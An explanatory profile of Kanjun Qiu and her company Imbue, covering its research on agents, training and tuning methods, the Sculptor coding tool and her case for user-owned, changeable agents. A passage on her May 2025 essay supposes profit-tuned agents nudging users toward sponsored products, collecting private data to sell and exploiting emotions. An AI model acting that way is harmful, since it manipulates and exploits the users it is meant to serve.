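# Kanjun Qiu on AI agents that serve human agency

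## Kanjun Qiu and her company, 2021 to 2026

Kanjun Qiu is the co-founder and chief executive of Imbue, an AI company that began as a research lab called Generally Intelligent and took its present name in 2023. In *Empowering humans in the age of AI*, Qiu (2025) argues that the main problem with AI is how to handle the changes it causes in who holds power. Software can do far more with AI than without it, and by default the added power goes to whoever builds and owns the software. In her view, people stay free only if they can make, change and control the AI tools that act for them.

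Her argument depends on a few technical terms. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what text comes next. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run and retrain the model without the help of the company that made it, so arguments about who controls AI are often about who holds the weights. Open source is an older, similar arrangement for code, in which developers publish their code under a licence that lets anyone read, change and share it.

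An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot answers a question about flights, while an agent compares the flights, checks the calendar and books one. Reinforcement learning is a way of training such software by trial and error. The program acts, often in a game or simulation, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Human agency is a person's ability to direct their own life and change what affects it. Qiu said in an autumn 2023 Latent Space interview, *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*, that her friends would describe her as obsessed with human agency.

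### Work before Imbue

Qiu studied computer science at MIT and worked in the High-Low Tech group of its Media Lab, where she taught computing with conductive thread, fabric and soft circuits. According to the profile *Lessons from Kanjun Qiu*, she used them in workshops that introduced middle and high school girls to computer science. She also co-wrote *Sew Electric*, a book that teaches children to program with electronics they can sew. In early 2025, she told Masters of Scale that she had wanted to make computing more accessible at the Media Lab, and that her company, Imbue, was "another variation on how to do that".

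Qiu went from MIT to the file-storage company Dropbox. Konrad and Cai, who profiled Imbue for Forbes in 2023, report that she started in business operations and became chief executive Drew Houston's first chief of staff. Josh Albrecht, an engineer she had met in 2014, then recruited her to Ember, a virtual-reality hardware startup that failed early.

The pair's next company, Sourceress, used machine learning to find people who might suit a job but were not looking for one. It went through the startup programme Y Combinator in 2017 and reached millions of dollars in sales. Language models could not yet write a decent email, so a team of human writers, helped by some automation, tailored the messages to candidates. (Qiu's *About* page says Sourceress raised $13 million; the Latent Space host's figure of $30 million looks like a slip.)

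By Qiu's account, Sourceress had two problems. Customers stopped paying once they had filled their vacancies, so they left sooner when the product worked well, and as the company grew it had to replace more revenue each year just to avoid shrinking. Hiring managers also had to trust that someone had properly vetted the candidates and chosen them for a reason, and Qiu told Latent Space that Sourceress never fully earned that trust. That experience led her to keep asking how a user would know whether an agent working unsupervised for long stretches had thought the situation through.

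### A company that kept changing its aim

Imbue dates its founding to 2021, and Qiu gives the same year in interviews, but the lab was already running by the end of 2020. In an episode of the company's podcast that Imbue (2020) published on 16 December 2020, she introduces herself and Albrecht by saying "We run Generally Intelligent". This fits the Forbes account that the founders closed Sourceress in late 2020, returned about $4 million to investors and let them move part of their stake into the new venture if they wished.

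The lab originally aimed to understand general intelligence. Around 2020, self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, began to work well on images as well as text. Qiu and Albrecht took this as a sign that machines might learn somewhat as people do. With $20 million raised in 2022, the lab trained agents by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, using Avalon, a simulator it built. In January 2023, Qiu told Ben Yeoh, host of the podcast Then Do Better, that the goal was general-purpose agents that people could safely deploy. She wanted a theory good enough to predict a model's behaviour from its training data, size and training procedure before anyone built it. She compared this to bridges and nuclear power plants, which can be dangerous but which engineers have made safe by understanding how they work.

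By that autumn Imbue had moved from simulated worlds to training large language models for what Qiu calls reasoning, meaning the planning, checking and revising that an agent needs to finish a task of many steps reliably. The agents in Avalon had learned to climb and to open doors with several switches and a lever, though not consistently, and they could not do anything that needed a plan. Qiu also did not want to use such an agent herself, since it gave her too little control over what it was doing.

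Investors backed this plan with $200 million in 2023. The Astera Institute, a nonprofit belonging to the cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb, led the round, joined by the chipmaker Nvidia, Kyle Vogt of the self-driving company Cruise and Simon Last of the software company Notion. The round valued Imbue at more than $1 billion. The notes to the Masters of Scale interview wrongly date that valuation to 2022, the year of the $20 million round. Imbue had about 20 employees, no public product and access to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which its founders claimed was roughly the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Several investors anonymously told Konrad and Cai that they doubted the team's credentials to run a serious research lab. The founders pointed to a handful of employees with academic backgrounds in AI research, neuroscience and plasma physics, and argued that this breadth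 was a strength. They said they had turned to a nonprofit as lead backer partly because it could wait longer for a product, although McCaleb said he still hoped for venture-style returns in the long run.

The models were for agents that would take over tasks. In 2023, Qiu compared this to household technology. A woman born in 1900 spent her days carrying water and feeding a stove, until cheap energy and the machines it ran freed her for other things. Computers still did nothing unless their owners sat in front of them, but Qiu thought they could similarly relieve people of mental drudgery if they could pay bills and arrange travel on their own.

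She had moved away from that picture by early 2025, and she has given two reasons. She told Masters of Scale that people struggled to delegate to a general agent because they could not tell what to trust it with. She had also come to see an agent as a layer between a person and a computer that gets things done by writing code. Giving people that layer, as a sort of higher-level programming language, seemed more useful to her than selling them an assistant.

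Her May 2025 essay gives the other reason, which is about power. Imbue had assumed that agents that automate people's computer tasks would automatically spread power. But the company that builds an agent controls the algorithm making decisions about the user's life, and its interests may not be the user's. An agent tuned for profit might nudge its user towards a sponsored product, gather private data to sell, or exploit the user's emotions to keep them engaged. Imbue would therefore build tools that let people make and control their own agents, beginning with a coding tool for engineers.

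The two reasons are separate, because a perfectly reliable assistant would solve the problem of delegation but not the problem of power. It could make the problem of power worse, since people would hand over more. The change in 2025 was therefore a change in priorities as well as product. Qiu had talked about reviving the personal computer since at least 2023, but now the question of who controls the agent came before the question of how much it could do.

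Imbue was also under commercial pressure, which the essay does not mention. In *A more radical Imbue*, published by the company in January 2026, Albrecht recalls that in early 2025 the founders worried whether they would ever ship a product and whether anyone would use it. Imbue's list of *Essays* credits the piece to Albrecht rather than Qiu, and in it he refers to "our CEO Kanjun and I". He describes a year of late nights that ended in October 2025, when Imbue released Sculptor, its coding tool and first product. He ranks that outcome in the top five per cent for startups, arguing that most never ship anything and few of the rest win daily users, but he gives no user numbers.

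Even so, Albrecht and Qiu were disillusioned. Over the holidays, each separately concluded that Imbue had come to operate like an ordinary startup, with feature roadmaps, performance metrics and managers. They responded by letting employees propose their own small, open projects and make every decision about them. Albrecht's reasons were that AI tools had made small projects quick to build, that small teams working in the open would serve the mission better, and that he and Qiu could not bear to run the company any other way. He does not say how the projects would earn money. In March 2026, Ashley Zhang, introducing the company's newsletter for Imbue, wrote that the team had gone from one product to a dozen parallel projects without changing size.

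### The podcast

The company's podcast also drifted from research to politics. Imbue announced it on 6 December 2020 in *Generally Intelligent #0* (2020), and named it Generally Intelligent, after the lab. Qiu and Albrecht had found that deep learning researchers shared their hunches and the lessons of their failed experiments only in reading groups and private chats, and they wanted to make both public. An early guest was Kelvin Guu of Google, who had worked on language models that look up facts in stored documents instead of memorising everything.

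The podcast returned in video form on 5 August 2025, after a gap of almost eleven months, and now also covered the economic, social and political effects of AI. The relaunch episode, Imbue's *From lawless spaces to true liberty*, was a conversation between Qiu and Matt Boulos, who leads the company's work on policy and safety. In November 2025 the designer Geoffrey Litt discussed software that its users can reshape. The podcast still covered research, and the April 2026 episode was about whether deep learning will get a scientific theory, which the lab had hoped for in 2023.

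### Metascience, and the psychology of learning

In October 2022, while the lab was still training agents in Avalon, Qiu and the physicist Michael Nielsen published *A Vision of Metascience*, a long essay on the social processes of science, such as peer review, grant-making and hiring. Qiu told Then Do Better that alien scientists would probably have discovered atoms, but that there is much less reason to think they would have PhD programmes and tenure. The essay concludes that these arrangements are accidents of history, and that people can design and test alternatives as they would other inventions. One of its proposals, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Vision of Metascience* (2022), is to fund by variance. Suppose four reviewers each give one project 7 out of 10, while another gets two 10s and two 2s. The averages are 7 and 6, so an ordinary committee picks the first project. A funder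 who goes by variance picks the second, because its variance is 16 and the first project's is 0. The reasoning is that a modest chance of an outstanding result is worth more than a good chance of a modest one, and that somebody else will fund the project everyone likes.

Nintil's *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience* objects that the range of possible institutions is large but not vast, and that the bottleneck is the difficulty of running experiments and comparing alternatives. The objection is fair, but Qiu and Nielsen had already written about that difficulty in an earlier piece, from February 2022, which is on her list of *Essays*. It could take decades to find out whether a new kind of grant, thought up in an afternoon, produced better science. Qiu's work on AI keeps more of the essay's politics than its method. She and Nielsen wanted outsiders with better ideas to be able to act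 without permission from established institutions, which tend to attack whatever threatens them. She now wants much the same for people who use software.

Qiu's writing on psychology borrows from machine learning. A model overfits when it fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data, and Qiu thinks many fears work like this. Her example is a soldier whose jumpiness is useful under shelling but harmful at home. Therapy, on this view, is retraining, and it has three steps: reaching the old belief, supplying evidence from present life, and letting the belief update. When a therapy fails, one can ask which step failed. She finds cognitive behavioural therapy good at supplying evidence but poor at reaching old beliefs, and finds the reverse for Internal Family Systems, in which patients talk to different "parts" of themselves.

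Qiu's three-part account is more a useful analogy than a finding. She cites no trial of it, only what she has seen in trying the techniques on herself and others, and she admitted to Yeoh that she was "abusing some terms". The soldier's case is closer to what machine learning researchers call distribution shift, where the lesson was sound but the world changed. On her site she lists the idea among her *Kanjectures*, guesses for which she invites evidence either way. In another, she suggests that beliefs are predictions and that predictions affect what people can notice, so a culture should be careful which stories it adopts. That helps explain why she spends so much effort on the stories people tell about AI. She told Masters of Scale that she wants to "topple" the one in which a very clever machine tells a human which parts to fetch and how to assemble them.

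In *Research as Understanding*, from October 2021, she applies the same interest to her own education. She had never tried to be a researcher because she believed that researchers set out to make discoveries. Then a mathematician friend asked her a question about probability that she could not answer from any textbook, and after a day at the whiteboard it occurred to him that perhaps nobody knew the answer. She decided that discovery is a by-product of trying to understand something until existing knowledge runs out. A footnote adds the more general point that "not understanding how any given process works reduces your sense of agency", which bears directly on software whose workings its users cannot see.

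## What she thinks agents need before people can rely on them

In October 2023, a host of the Latent Space podcast asked Qiu which of Imbue's own agents was the most successful. "The agents don't work," she said. The exceptions did very small jobs, such as changing the colour of a button on a website. Imbue also had an agent that wrote tests for its code, but it went wrong all the time.

Qiu said the biggest blocker to agents with larger goals was that the underlying models could not reason reliably. She compared the missing skill to writing an essay. A writer drafts something, sees a gap, does more research, rearranges the outline, and may find that the goal has changed.

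An agent also has to know when to stop and ask. Before it books a flight, it should consider how sure it is that this is the right one. Qiu wanted an agent to ask only when the risk is high. In an invented example, an agent is 95 per cent sure of a flight, and a wrong ticket would waste $400. The expected loss is $20, which easily justifies a ten-second question, though the same doubt about an aisle seat would not. The rule works only if the agent judges its own certainty accurately, so Qiu counted that judgement as part of reasoning.

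Imbue's remedy was to train models to reason from the start. People rarely write down how they reason, so the company generated examples. Qiu wanted models to learn strategies such as noticing confusion, then asking what the original claim was and whether the evidence supports it. She argued that because people invented these strategies, developers can write data that teaches them to models. She also valued code, which she called "the most explicit example of reasoning data on the internet", because a program defines each variable and then uses it as defined.

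Qiu thought better models were only part of what agents needed, and estimated that half or more of the work lay in making an unpredictable model dependable for its user. She wanted people to be able to see an agent's steps, edit its plan while it worked, and fork it, which means copying it partway through a task so the copies can try different things. She conceded that opaque agents might one day work and be fairly general, but said people should not want them.

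An agent's written reasoning is more model output and may not be what determined its action. Qiu's proposal partly addresses this concern, because a user can change a step, rerun the agent, and see whether the conclusion changes too. If it never does, the written steps probably had little effect on it.

### What Avalon taught her

Her dislike of opaque agents came partly from Avalon, a set of simulated 3D worlds that eight engineers built in six to eight weeks. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman et al., 2022), a paper Qiu co-wrote, describes 20 tasks for agents in these computer-generated worlds. Sixteen were basic, such as eating, climbing, throwing and opening doors. The other four, such as finding hidden food or surviving in a mixed landscape, combined several basic skills. Every task used the same reward, the change in the agent's energy, which rose when it ate and dropped when a predator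 attacked it or it fell too far. The agent saw a small image with depth information and moved its head and hands much like a player in a virtual-reality headset.

The team tried three standard learning methods. PPO and IMPALA learn directly which actions earn reward, while DreamerV2 also learns a model of the world and practises inside it. The team trained agents on the basic tasks, then tested them on all 20. For comparison, 32 volunteers played the 1,000 test worlds for about 215 hours. In the scores below, 1 matches the average human and 0 matches an agent acting at random.

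| | PPO | DreamerV2 | IMPALA | IMPALA, ten times the training | IMPALA, no curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tasks | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.274 | 0.000 |
| Combined tasks | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.000 |
| All tasks | 0.165 | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.228 | 0.000 |

The curriculum made worlds slightly harder after a success and slightly easier after a failure. Without it, the agents almost never reached food, so they had nothing to learn from. Qiu concluded from this that a learner needs frequent signal. The scores on the combined tasks also fit her view that pure reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach agents to plan. No method scored above 0.13 on opening doors, and some agents opened them by jumping while holding the latch.

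Her conclusion about planning goes beyond the experiment's results. The agents started with no knowledge, and Albrecht and colleagues had time to try only a few methods. Avalon shows that trial and error from scratch did not produce planning at that scale. It has little bearing on reinforcement learning applied to a language model that already knows a great deal, the approach the large labs later took.

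Imbue's move to language models owed something to SayCan, an experiment that had impressed Qiu, in which robots reasoned in ordinary sentences.

### The 70-billion-parameter model

In early 2024, about a dozen people at Imbue trained a language model with 70 billion parameters, using 4,088 Nvidia H100 chips in 511 computers. According to Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model*, about a tenth of the machines failed to boot at first, and a design error had split the network into eight separate networks. Imbue came to expect about 3 per cent of its machines to break each week, mostly the same few faulty ones.

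A run that size is too expensive to repeat, so the team had to choose its hyperparameters well beforehand. These are the settings that developers fix before training, such as the number of layers or how fast the weights change. Imbue chose them with CARBS, or Cost-Aware Pareto Region Bayesian Search, which began when Abe Fetterman, a plasma physicist at the company, tried to automate his own tuning. Fetterman, Kitanidis and colleagues (2023), in *Tune As You Scale*, with Qiu again a co-author, set out the method. In simplified form, it works like this:

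1. Train some small models, and record each one's settings, score and cost in training time.
2. Keep the runs on the "Pareto front", meaning those that either scored higher or cost less than each other run. If a one-hour run scores 60, a two-hour run 70 and a three-hour run 65, the third drops out, because the second was both better and cheaper.
3. Make small random changes to the settings of the runs on the front to get new candidates.
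4. Predict each candidate's score and cost from past runs, using Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate their own uncertainty. A further Gaussian process predicts the best score to expect at that cost.
5. Give each candidate the value E[max(0, *y* − *b*)] × exp(−*d*²/2σ²) × *p*. Here *y* is its predicted score, *b* the best score expected at its cost, *d* its distance from the nearest run on the front, σ the search radius and *p* the chance that training will not fail. E is the average over the uncertainty in *y*.
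6. Train the candidate with the highest value, add the result to the record, and return to step 2.

CARBS also repeats some runs on the front to guard against a lucky result misdirecting the search. The front covers runs that use different amounts of compute, so it shows how the best settings change as models grow, and developers can extrapolate to a model too large to tune directly. On ProcGen, a set of 16 video games, Fetterman and colleagues tuned 13 settings of plain PPO. The tuned PPO beat the previous best scores by more than 16 per cent in the same training time, or matched them in a quarter of the time.

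The team ran more than 1,400 small experiments on the language model's mix of training data and over 400 on scaling. They then trained a trial model with 7 billion parameters, followed by the full model, which trained without trouble on the first attempt and scored about what the team had predicted from the small runs. This was an engineering success, but it did not necessarily support Qiu's theory of reasoning.

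Imbue's *Training a 70B model from scratch* (2024) reports that the company's model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on reasoning benchmarks and approached Meta's Llama 3 70B. Imbue's model was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Llama 3 on more than seven times as many. The GPT-4o result means little because, as *Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding* explains, Imbue had fine-tuned its own model on the same 11 sets of questions, while GPT-4o got only a prompt. All the models also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, which hurt GPT-4o badly on maths problems. GPT-4o still won on a set of science questions.

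Llama 3 is a fairer comparison because Imbue fine-tuned it in the same way, and nearly matching it with so much less data was impressive. But Imbue had also set out to match the scale of an older general model, Llama 2 70B. *Open-sourcing CARBS* reports that Imbue's model did about as well as Llama 2 on most datasets but worse overall on the measure Imbue used for tuning, mainly because of maths and science questions. Optimising for reasoning had produced no visible advantage on these tests, although one-letter answers hardly test the planning, checking and revising that Qiu meant by reasoning.

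The experiments on training data also count somewhat against her claim about code. Python helped only about as much as ordinary web text, even though questions about Python made up roughly 40 per cent of the score, and other programming languages did not help noticeably. Books and Wikipedia helped most. The models were small and answered in single letters, so code might still help larger models that reason at length. The result is still awkward for her because it came from her own company's best experiment on the question.

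Imbue released CARBS, scripts for checking the health of a cluster, cleaned versions of the 11 public datasets, its own handwritten counterparts to them, a new set of questions about code, and 450,000 human judgements of question quality. "We're not releasing the weights," Albrecht said of its model in Latent Space's *State of the Art* (2024), explaining that the tools would help other people train their own. His fellow guest Jonathan Frankle, of the data company Databricks, agreed that plenty of weights were already available and that nobody had published this kind of material. Imbue did put the weights of one 70-billion-parameter model online, a version of Llama 3 that rates the quality of questions.

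### From reasoning to verification

By April 2025, in a post that Imbue shared to introduce Sculptor, Qiu was asking a different question: "AI agents can write code—but how do we know if it's good?" Sculptor's early version looked for missing tests, memory leaks and similar faults, and could start other agents to fix them. In *Beyond the Prototype*, Albrecht (2025) argued to engineers that an agent's prototype can look finished long before it is fit to join a large, established codebase, and that developers need evidence of how the code behaves, from automatic checks, explicit specifications and safe testing.

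The version released in October 2025 ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each agent worked in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the project. The team explained in its *Show HN* post on Hacker News that a developer could therefore tell an agent to keep running the code until it worked, without approving every command. Imbue left the developer's own copy alone until they chose to merge the changes. To inspect the work first, they could turn on a feature that mirrored the agent's files in their own editor. Imbue's *Pairing Mode* guide explains that the app sets aside the developer's unfinished changes and puts them back afterwards.

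This differs from Qiu's 2023 answer to the flight-booking problem, which was for agents to recognise a risky step and ask. Sculptor instead makes most steps harmless, so the agent rarely has to ask and the person reviews the result at the end. According to the launch post, users would later be able to fork an agent's conversation or roll back its container, much as Qiu had wanted two years earlier. The approach suits code very well because a developer can run it, test it and throw it away. It would not help much with buying an airline ticket, because the purchase may be impossible to undo and no test suite can check whether the ticket is the right one.

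Sculptor had a decent reception for a first product. Albrecht, writing for Imbue, said it drew more attention than the company expected and that many people kept using it week after week despite its bugs and complexity. On Hacker News, some readers offered congratulations, and one didn't understand the terms "container" and "pairing".

Imbue has since made the app open source. According to Imbue's *Sculptor* page in August 2026, the app works with any model, and users can write plugins or replace the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and runs its steps. Developers therefore need not rely on one company's model or idea of a good review when checking an agent's work, though they still do the reviewing themselves. In its *Sculptor* repository on GitHub, Imbue calls the app an active beta and describes the basic routine as giving an agent a task, reviewing its changes and merging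 them.

### What the large labs did instead

The Latent Space hosts had already put the opposing view to Qiu in 2023, citing the programmer George Hotz. He thought that people are not that complicated and that a model with enough computing power would infer the reasons behind their decisions. Qiu replied that Imbue's approach was much more explicit, and that it taught its models particular strategies with particular data. If Hotz was right, the largest labs would get reasoning from scale and further training, and nobody would need a company that specialized in it.

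The labs' general models did learn to reason, using methods from both sides. Microsoft AI (2026) gives extra weight to science, maths and code midway through training its MAI-Thinking-1 model, to prepare it for reinforcement learning on reasoning. That is close to Qiu's idea that code teaches reasoning. But Microsoft uses no text generated by language models in the first stage of training, where Imbue had used it. Microsoft also relies on reinforcement learning, which Qiu had given up on in its pure form. Imbue's own choices also favour the rival view, since it sold its first product as *The missing UI for Claude Code*, an interface to a large lab's agent.

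Qiu was right that agents would become useful as their reasoning improved, though she seems to have been wrong about who had to improve it. Her point about reliability has lasted better. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). The progress is remarkable, but Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on most of the projects.

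*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Qiu said in 2023 that an agent that works half the time is "really annoying". The tasks have grown from button colours to an afternoon's research, so a 46 per cent success rate is worth far more than it was then. But success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Someone who does not know which kind of task they are handing over still has to check the work.

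### Intelligence, and her forecasts

Qiu does not think intelligence is unique to brains. She told Boulos on Imbue's podcast in August 2025 that AI does "the same computation that our brains are doing". It takes in information, runs it through some model of the world, and produces outputs that can become actions. This definition is very loose, and a thermostat nearly meets it, but it explains why she sees no fixed barrier to machines doing most of what people do.

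Qiu thinks AI mostly lacks information. People complain that it has no taste, which she attributes to it not being inside their heads and knowing much less about their situation than they do. In 2023 she made a similar point about memory, doubting that looking things up in stored documents could replace the countless small facts a scientist gathers over a career. She also thinks people stay useful because somebody has to be responsible, as a surgeon is to a patient, and a machine cannot be punished or fired in any way that matters.

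Her forecasts have been cautious for the head of an AI company. In August 2025 she told Boulos that programming would "probably" be automated within ten years. She did not expect all jobs to be automated in that time, though it would not surprise her if they were within fifty years. She expected code to be automated early because it is a closed loop: a program can be run and its result fed straight back. Robert Wright, however, titled one segment of *Human Agency vs "Agentic" AI* (Wright, 2025) "Kanjun: Takeoff has already begun", where takeoff means a sharp acceleration in AI progress.

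Programming already seems to be changing faster than forecast. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) reports that figure from the company's own securities filing. Anthropic makes the model and is not a typical employer. Its engineers still direct and review the work, so the job of programming still exists there, but it has become roughly what Qiu and Boulos expected when they described a future in which many more engineers act like chief technology officers. Qiu's forecast about jobs in general has nine years left, but the jump on the Remote Labor Index makes it less certain than when she made it.

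Qiu's prediction about agents was closer. In April 2026, opening an event that Imbue recorded and published, she said Imbue expected agents to start making decisions on people's behalf, and representing them, "at the end of the year". *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for an instruction.

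## Her case for agents that people own and can change

Once an agent can spend its user's money without waiting for an instruction, it matters a great deal whose interests it serves. Qiu's argument for owning agents goes like this:

1. Software gives power to whoever builds and owns it.
2. The companies that own the most popular software earn money by holding people's attention and making it hard to leave.
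3. Agents will make more and more of people's decisions for them.
4. An agent that people rent from such a company will therefore bend towards the company's interests.
5. AI is making code cheap to write, so people could own and change their agents instead.

Qiu blames much of this on the cost of making software. A company has to hire expensive developers and then earn the money back. She said on Imbue's podcast in August 2025 that, as a result, software usually either sells things to people or sells people to someone else. Its makers may mean no harm, but once a platform has locked its users in, it can treat them worse without losing them. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this decline "enshittification". Qiu cited him that October on The Verge's podcast Decoder, in an episode transcribed as Imbue's *Closed vs. open AI ecosystems* (2025). She also thought it strange that people need to detox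 from their phones, and said she would replace her sofa if she had to detox from it.

Qiu calls the social media feed the first AI agent, because it already decides what people see, and she thinks it is out of control. In the week of the Decoder interview, OpenAI announced that people could use Expedia, Spotify, Zillow and other services from inside ChatGPT. Qiu compared this to iOS, Apple's phone operating system, with one company standing between people and all their apps.

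Qiu distinguishes empowerment, being able to do something new, from control, having the final say over how it works. She called OpenAI's kit for building agents "super empowering", but an agent made with it runs on OpenAI's servers, and its developer has to follow OpenAI's rules and pay its fees. She also gave an example of losing control, which she admitted was trivial. When Imbue tried to register Sculptor with the App Store, Apple banned the company, and it took several days and some contacts inside Apple to undo the ban.

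The weakest part of Qiu's argument is the claim that a rented agent will favor the company over the user. A company that charges $20 a month for an agent loses that income if customers cancel because the agent keeps booking bad hotels, and Qiu expects OpenAI to want good safeguards and decent apps. Her case therefore depends on lock-in. An agent that knows a person's habits and has access to all their accounts may well be harder to leave than a film-streaming service, but personal agents are too new for anyone to know how much harder.

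### The personal computer as a precedent

Qiu compares the present to the 1960s, when people expected everyone to share a few supercomputers through terminals. Then, in her telling, a small group at the research centre Xerox PARC invented the mouse, windows, files and folders, and ordinary people could have computers of their own. She thinks AI needs inventions of the same kind. (The mouse came from Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute, before PARC opened in 1970.)

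Personal computers and then phones did spread, but the platforms built to capture attention that Qiu complains about grew up on those devices. People owned their devices but had no say over the software on companies' servers. Cheap code could also leave people without that control, which may be why Qiu told Decoder that payments, economic arrangements and policy have to change along with the technology.

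She wants someone to invent a better interface than chat. In Imbue's *Malleable software and human agency*, she told the designer Geoffrey Litt that the questions research tools ask about her query before starting are useless to her, because she would rather see some output and say which part she dislikes. She added that language models give people a lot of text when they could prepare a presentation. Litt said nobody should have to ask a model to move a box three pixels.

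Qiu also worries about what chat does to people's thinking. She spent about a month writing a piece with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and was delighted with it. After a week away, she found that the piece sounded nothing like her and rewrote it without AI. She suspects that a model pulls its user towards the most likely thought, which is then hard to escape. She much prefers the spreadsheet, which shows people the whole system as they build it and so teaches them how it works. She would like all software to be like clay, but told Litt she didn't know how to make it that way.

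### Changing software where people use it

Imbue's *We build tools that put software under your control* calls the company's alternative an open agent ecosystem, a market in which people can inspect, change and own their agents and move their data between services. At Imbue's April 2026 event, Qiu said she wanted more people to have agents that express their own values, perhaps with their data stored locally.

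Such a market would need malleable software, which users can change themselves while using it. Qiu's example is a doctor worn out by an electronic records system full of fields that don't suit the work. In the future she describes, the doctor would tell an agent what was wrong and the agent would change the program right away.

Litt, who works at the software company Notion, studied this problem at Ink & Switch, an independent research lab. He and his colleagues found that an AI that writes code removes only one of the obstacles. Suppose someone runs a weekly seminar and wants to order the right number of pizzas automatically. An AI can write them a new app, but they need a button inside Uber Eats, and they have no way to add one. App stores are designed for users who never edit the code. Opening a spreadsheet, by contrast, also opens its editor.

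Ink & Switch built a system called Patchwork to see what else was needed. People use it to write documents together, and they can edit their writing tools in the same way. Litt's group noticed that someone who wants to change a tool may have five minutes, but not an hour, so the change has to take effect immediately. That change may then break the tool for everyone else. Patchwork therefore keeps versions, so people can copy a tool, experiment on the copy, and merge it back if it works.

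Sharing software limits how much each person can change it, and better tools can't remove that limit. Litt gave the example of two to-do apps that share data, where one can assign a task to several people and the other to only one. Someone using the second app may not realise that a colleague is already working on the task. Qiu's doctor would have the same problem if they removed a tiresome field that the pharmacist relied on.

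Updates are another difficulty, because users who have changed a program must reconcile each new official version with their own. Qiu thought users could either leave the core alone and add pieces around it, as plug-ins do, or change the core and have AI repair it, with tests to confirm that the program still behaves properly. She admitted that Imbue's tests did not yet cover everything a program does. Litt guessed that about 80 per cent of the repairs were routine and was optimistic that AI would soon handle most of those.

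Somebody also has to pay for upkeep. In the 1990s, Apple's OpenDoc let people combine small components from different companies, and customers did not know whom to call when something broke. In response, Qiu proposes a licence called Common Source, under which users could read and change the code but would still pay its authors, largely for maintenance. Unhappy customers could stop paying, and the authors might be unable to help those who had changed the program too much.

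Litt loved the idea but called it tricky, because many open-source business models have failed and anyone with the code can probably now make a copy that is legally different. The objection is serious because Qiu's plan depends on code being easy to produce, which also makes such copies easy to produce. Imbue's recent tools don't test Common Source. Two of them, mngr and Latchkey, carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them for free.

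### A social feed, step by step

In her May 2025 essay, Qiu said she would like to make her own Twitter feed, one that focuses on friends and thoughtful topics and isn't designed to provoke her. Imbue has since released two tools that partly meet that goal. Latchkey came out on 30 March 2026 and Bouncer on 9 April, according to Product Hunt's *Imbue* page.

Bouncer hides unwanted posts on X, formerly Twitter. Its creator, the engineer Millan Philipose, explains in Imbue's *Bouncer* (2026) that his feed left him angry and defeated, but that when he gave it up he missed local political news and events where he had made friends. Suppose that someone with the same problem wants to see less "rage politics". The code repository for Imbue's *Bouncer* sets out what happens:

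1. The user opens X in a browser as usual and gives Bouncer the phrase "rage politics".
2. X chooses some posts and sends them to the browser.
3. Bouncer watches the page for new posts and copies out their text and images.
4. An AI model decides whether each post matches the phrase, and gives a reason.
5. Bouncer hides the matching posts and lists them with the reasons, so that the user can check them.

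| | Default arrangement | What the user can change | Who could cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | X's page, with Bouncer's filters on top | The filters and Bouncer's code | X, by redesigning its page; Google or Apple, by removing Bouncer from its store |
| Data | X holds and ranks the posts; Imbue's servers process them | Process the posts on their own computer | X, by withholding posts |
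| Credentials | The user's ordinary X login | Nothing | X, by suspending the account |
| Model | Imbue runs Gemma 4, an open model | Use another company's model, or a small one on their own computer | Whichever company runs the model; nobody, once it is on the user's computer |

The interface is close to what Qiu and Litt wanted, since the user gives an instruction in words and sees the result on the page. But someone who keeps the default settings now has to trust Imbue as well as X. Philipose says Imbue runs the model in its own data centre "for now" and is working on getting it onto people's laptops and phones. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, Imbue's *Bouncer* already offers an on-device mode with a smaller Gemma model, and it does not collect identifying data.

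Bouncer can only remove posts. Imbue says the feed itself improves too, because X's algorithm responds when people stop looking at certain posts. Philipose estimates this takes a day or two, while according to the store listing it happens "within hours". Even if the feed does improve, X still chooses which posts to show and can change how it chooses them.

To rank posts from scratch, an agent would have to fetch them itself, which is the kind of job Latchkey is for. According to Imbue's *Overview* of the tool, the user logs in to a service once, and Latchkey encrypts the resulting token, a string that grants access to the account, and stores it on the user's computer. The agent writes an ordinary web request without the token, and Latchkey adds the token as the request goes out. The agent never needs to see the token, although it can still do whatever the token permits.

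Imbue's *Latchkey* page lists Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and many other services, but not X. Users can add any service that accepts a fixed token, but X would have to issue the token and could later revoke it. A person with a token from X and a model on their own machine could control the display, the ranking, the stored credentials and the model, but X would still control the supply of posts.

### What renting has going for it

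Qiu accepts that cheap software does not break network effects. She said on the August 2025 podcast that she can't move to another social network and still reach all her friends. She proposes that people stay on the network but use their own interface, which works only if they can access their own data. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, are more hopeful. They argue that agents make it cheap to connect services and hard for platforms to prevent it, since an agent can use a page designed for people. They may be right about the technology, but platforms also have rules. Qiu noted that LinkedIn forbids its members to use a bot. She addresses separately whether the law should override such rules.

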